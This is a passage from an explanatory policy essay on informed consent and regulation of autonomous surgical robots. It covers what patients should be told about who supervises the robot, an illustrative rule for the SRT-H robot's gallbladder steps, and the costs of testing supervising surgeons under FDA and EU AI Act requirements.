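Doctors generally have to tell patients about the important risks of an operation and the reasonable alternatives. Since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, a risk counts as important in the United Kingdom if a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance to it. Some US states use a similar test, while others require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would.

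The AI Act does little to change this for surgery. Its transparency article requires manufacturers to tell hospitals about a system's limits and oversight measures, but does not require anyone to tell patients.

There is a case for telling patients who can override a surgical robot. If the robot selects the tissue and cuts it, the operation's safety depends partly on the person supervising, and many patients would reasonably want to know about that person, especially if she were in another city and watching four operations at once. One objection is that surgeons do not explain every instrument, and that technical detail can distract from the main risks. However, a robot that selects tissue differs from an instrument such as a stapler, which the surgeon positions.

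Telling a patient that "the surgeon can override the robot at any time" could mislead him if the robot moves too fast for her to react. A more honest explanation would cover four points:

- which steps the robot performs by itself
- who supervises it, and from where
- whether that person can finish the operation by hand
- whether there is any step that she could not stop in time

The surgeon should also mention how many patients have had the operation with this version of the robot. Explaining all this takes a minute or two at most. Consent would not excuse negligent supervision, but the information would let the patient choose a conventional operation instead.

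### A rule for one robot

Suppose a manufacturer developed SRT-H for use on patients. A rule based on the three axes, with an added entry for harm, might read as follows, with illustrative numbers.

- **What:** The robot may clip and cut the cystic duct and the artery to the gallbladder. It may not free the gallbladder from the liver.
- **Where:** It may work in an adult's abdomen once the surgeon has exposed both tubes, and must stop if blood hides either of them.
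- **How:** It may use only the software version and endoscope that the manufacturer tested together.
- **Worst plausible error:** It cuts the common bile duct, which can require major repair surgery.
- **Surgeon's duties:** A surgeon who can finish the operation by hand watches throughout. She confirms the identity of each tube before the first clip and again before the cut.
- **Limit on the robot:** Within 10 mm of the common bile duct, it moves at no more than 2 mm a second. If the surgeon needs 1.5 seconds to notice an error and stop the robot, the instrument travels 3 mm.
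- **Changes:** After a change to the software or endoscope that could affect how the robot fails, the manufacturer repeats the tests, including a test of whether surgeons catch its errors.

For ROBODOC, the same headings would produce a shorter list of duties, because the surgeon would not have to confirm each cut.

Regulators could do this under existing law. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it can attach special controls, which are requirements for that type of device. In the EU, the oversight measures could go into the instructions for use that the AI Act will require.

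Writing rules only for the robots that exist, starting with those that act by themselves, would take less work than writing one for every combination of task, site and method. Five kinds of site and six methods would give 30 combinations for each task, most of them with no robot. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems.

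The main new expense would be testing the surgeons who supervise the robot. A test could use about 60 staged errors, with six surgeons each facing ten in a simulator, and would be affordable for one version of one robot. Four major updates a year would raise the total to 240 errors if each required a new test. Manufacturers would pay for most of this, but regulators would need staff who understand both surgery and machine learning to judge whether the errors were realistic and which updates required a new test.

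Duplicate checks under the AI Act and existing product law would burden small companies most. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from an industry lobby group, estimates that these checks would cost a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year. The group has an interest in a high figure, but duplication is a reasonable concern. Regulators could limit it by accepting one set of supervision tests for both the medical device regulation and the AI Act.
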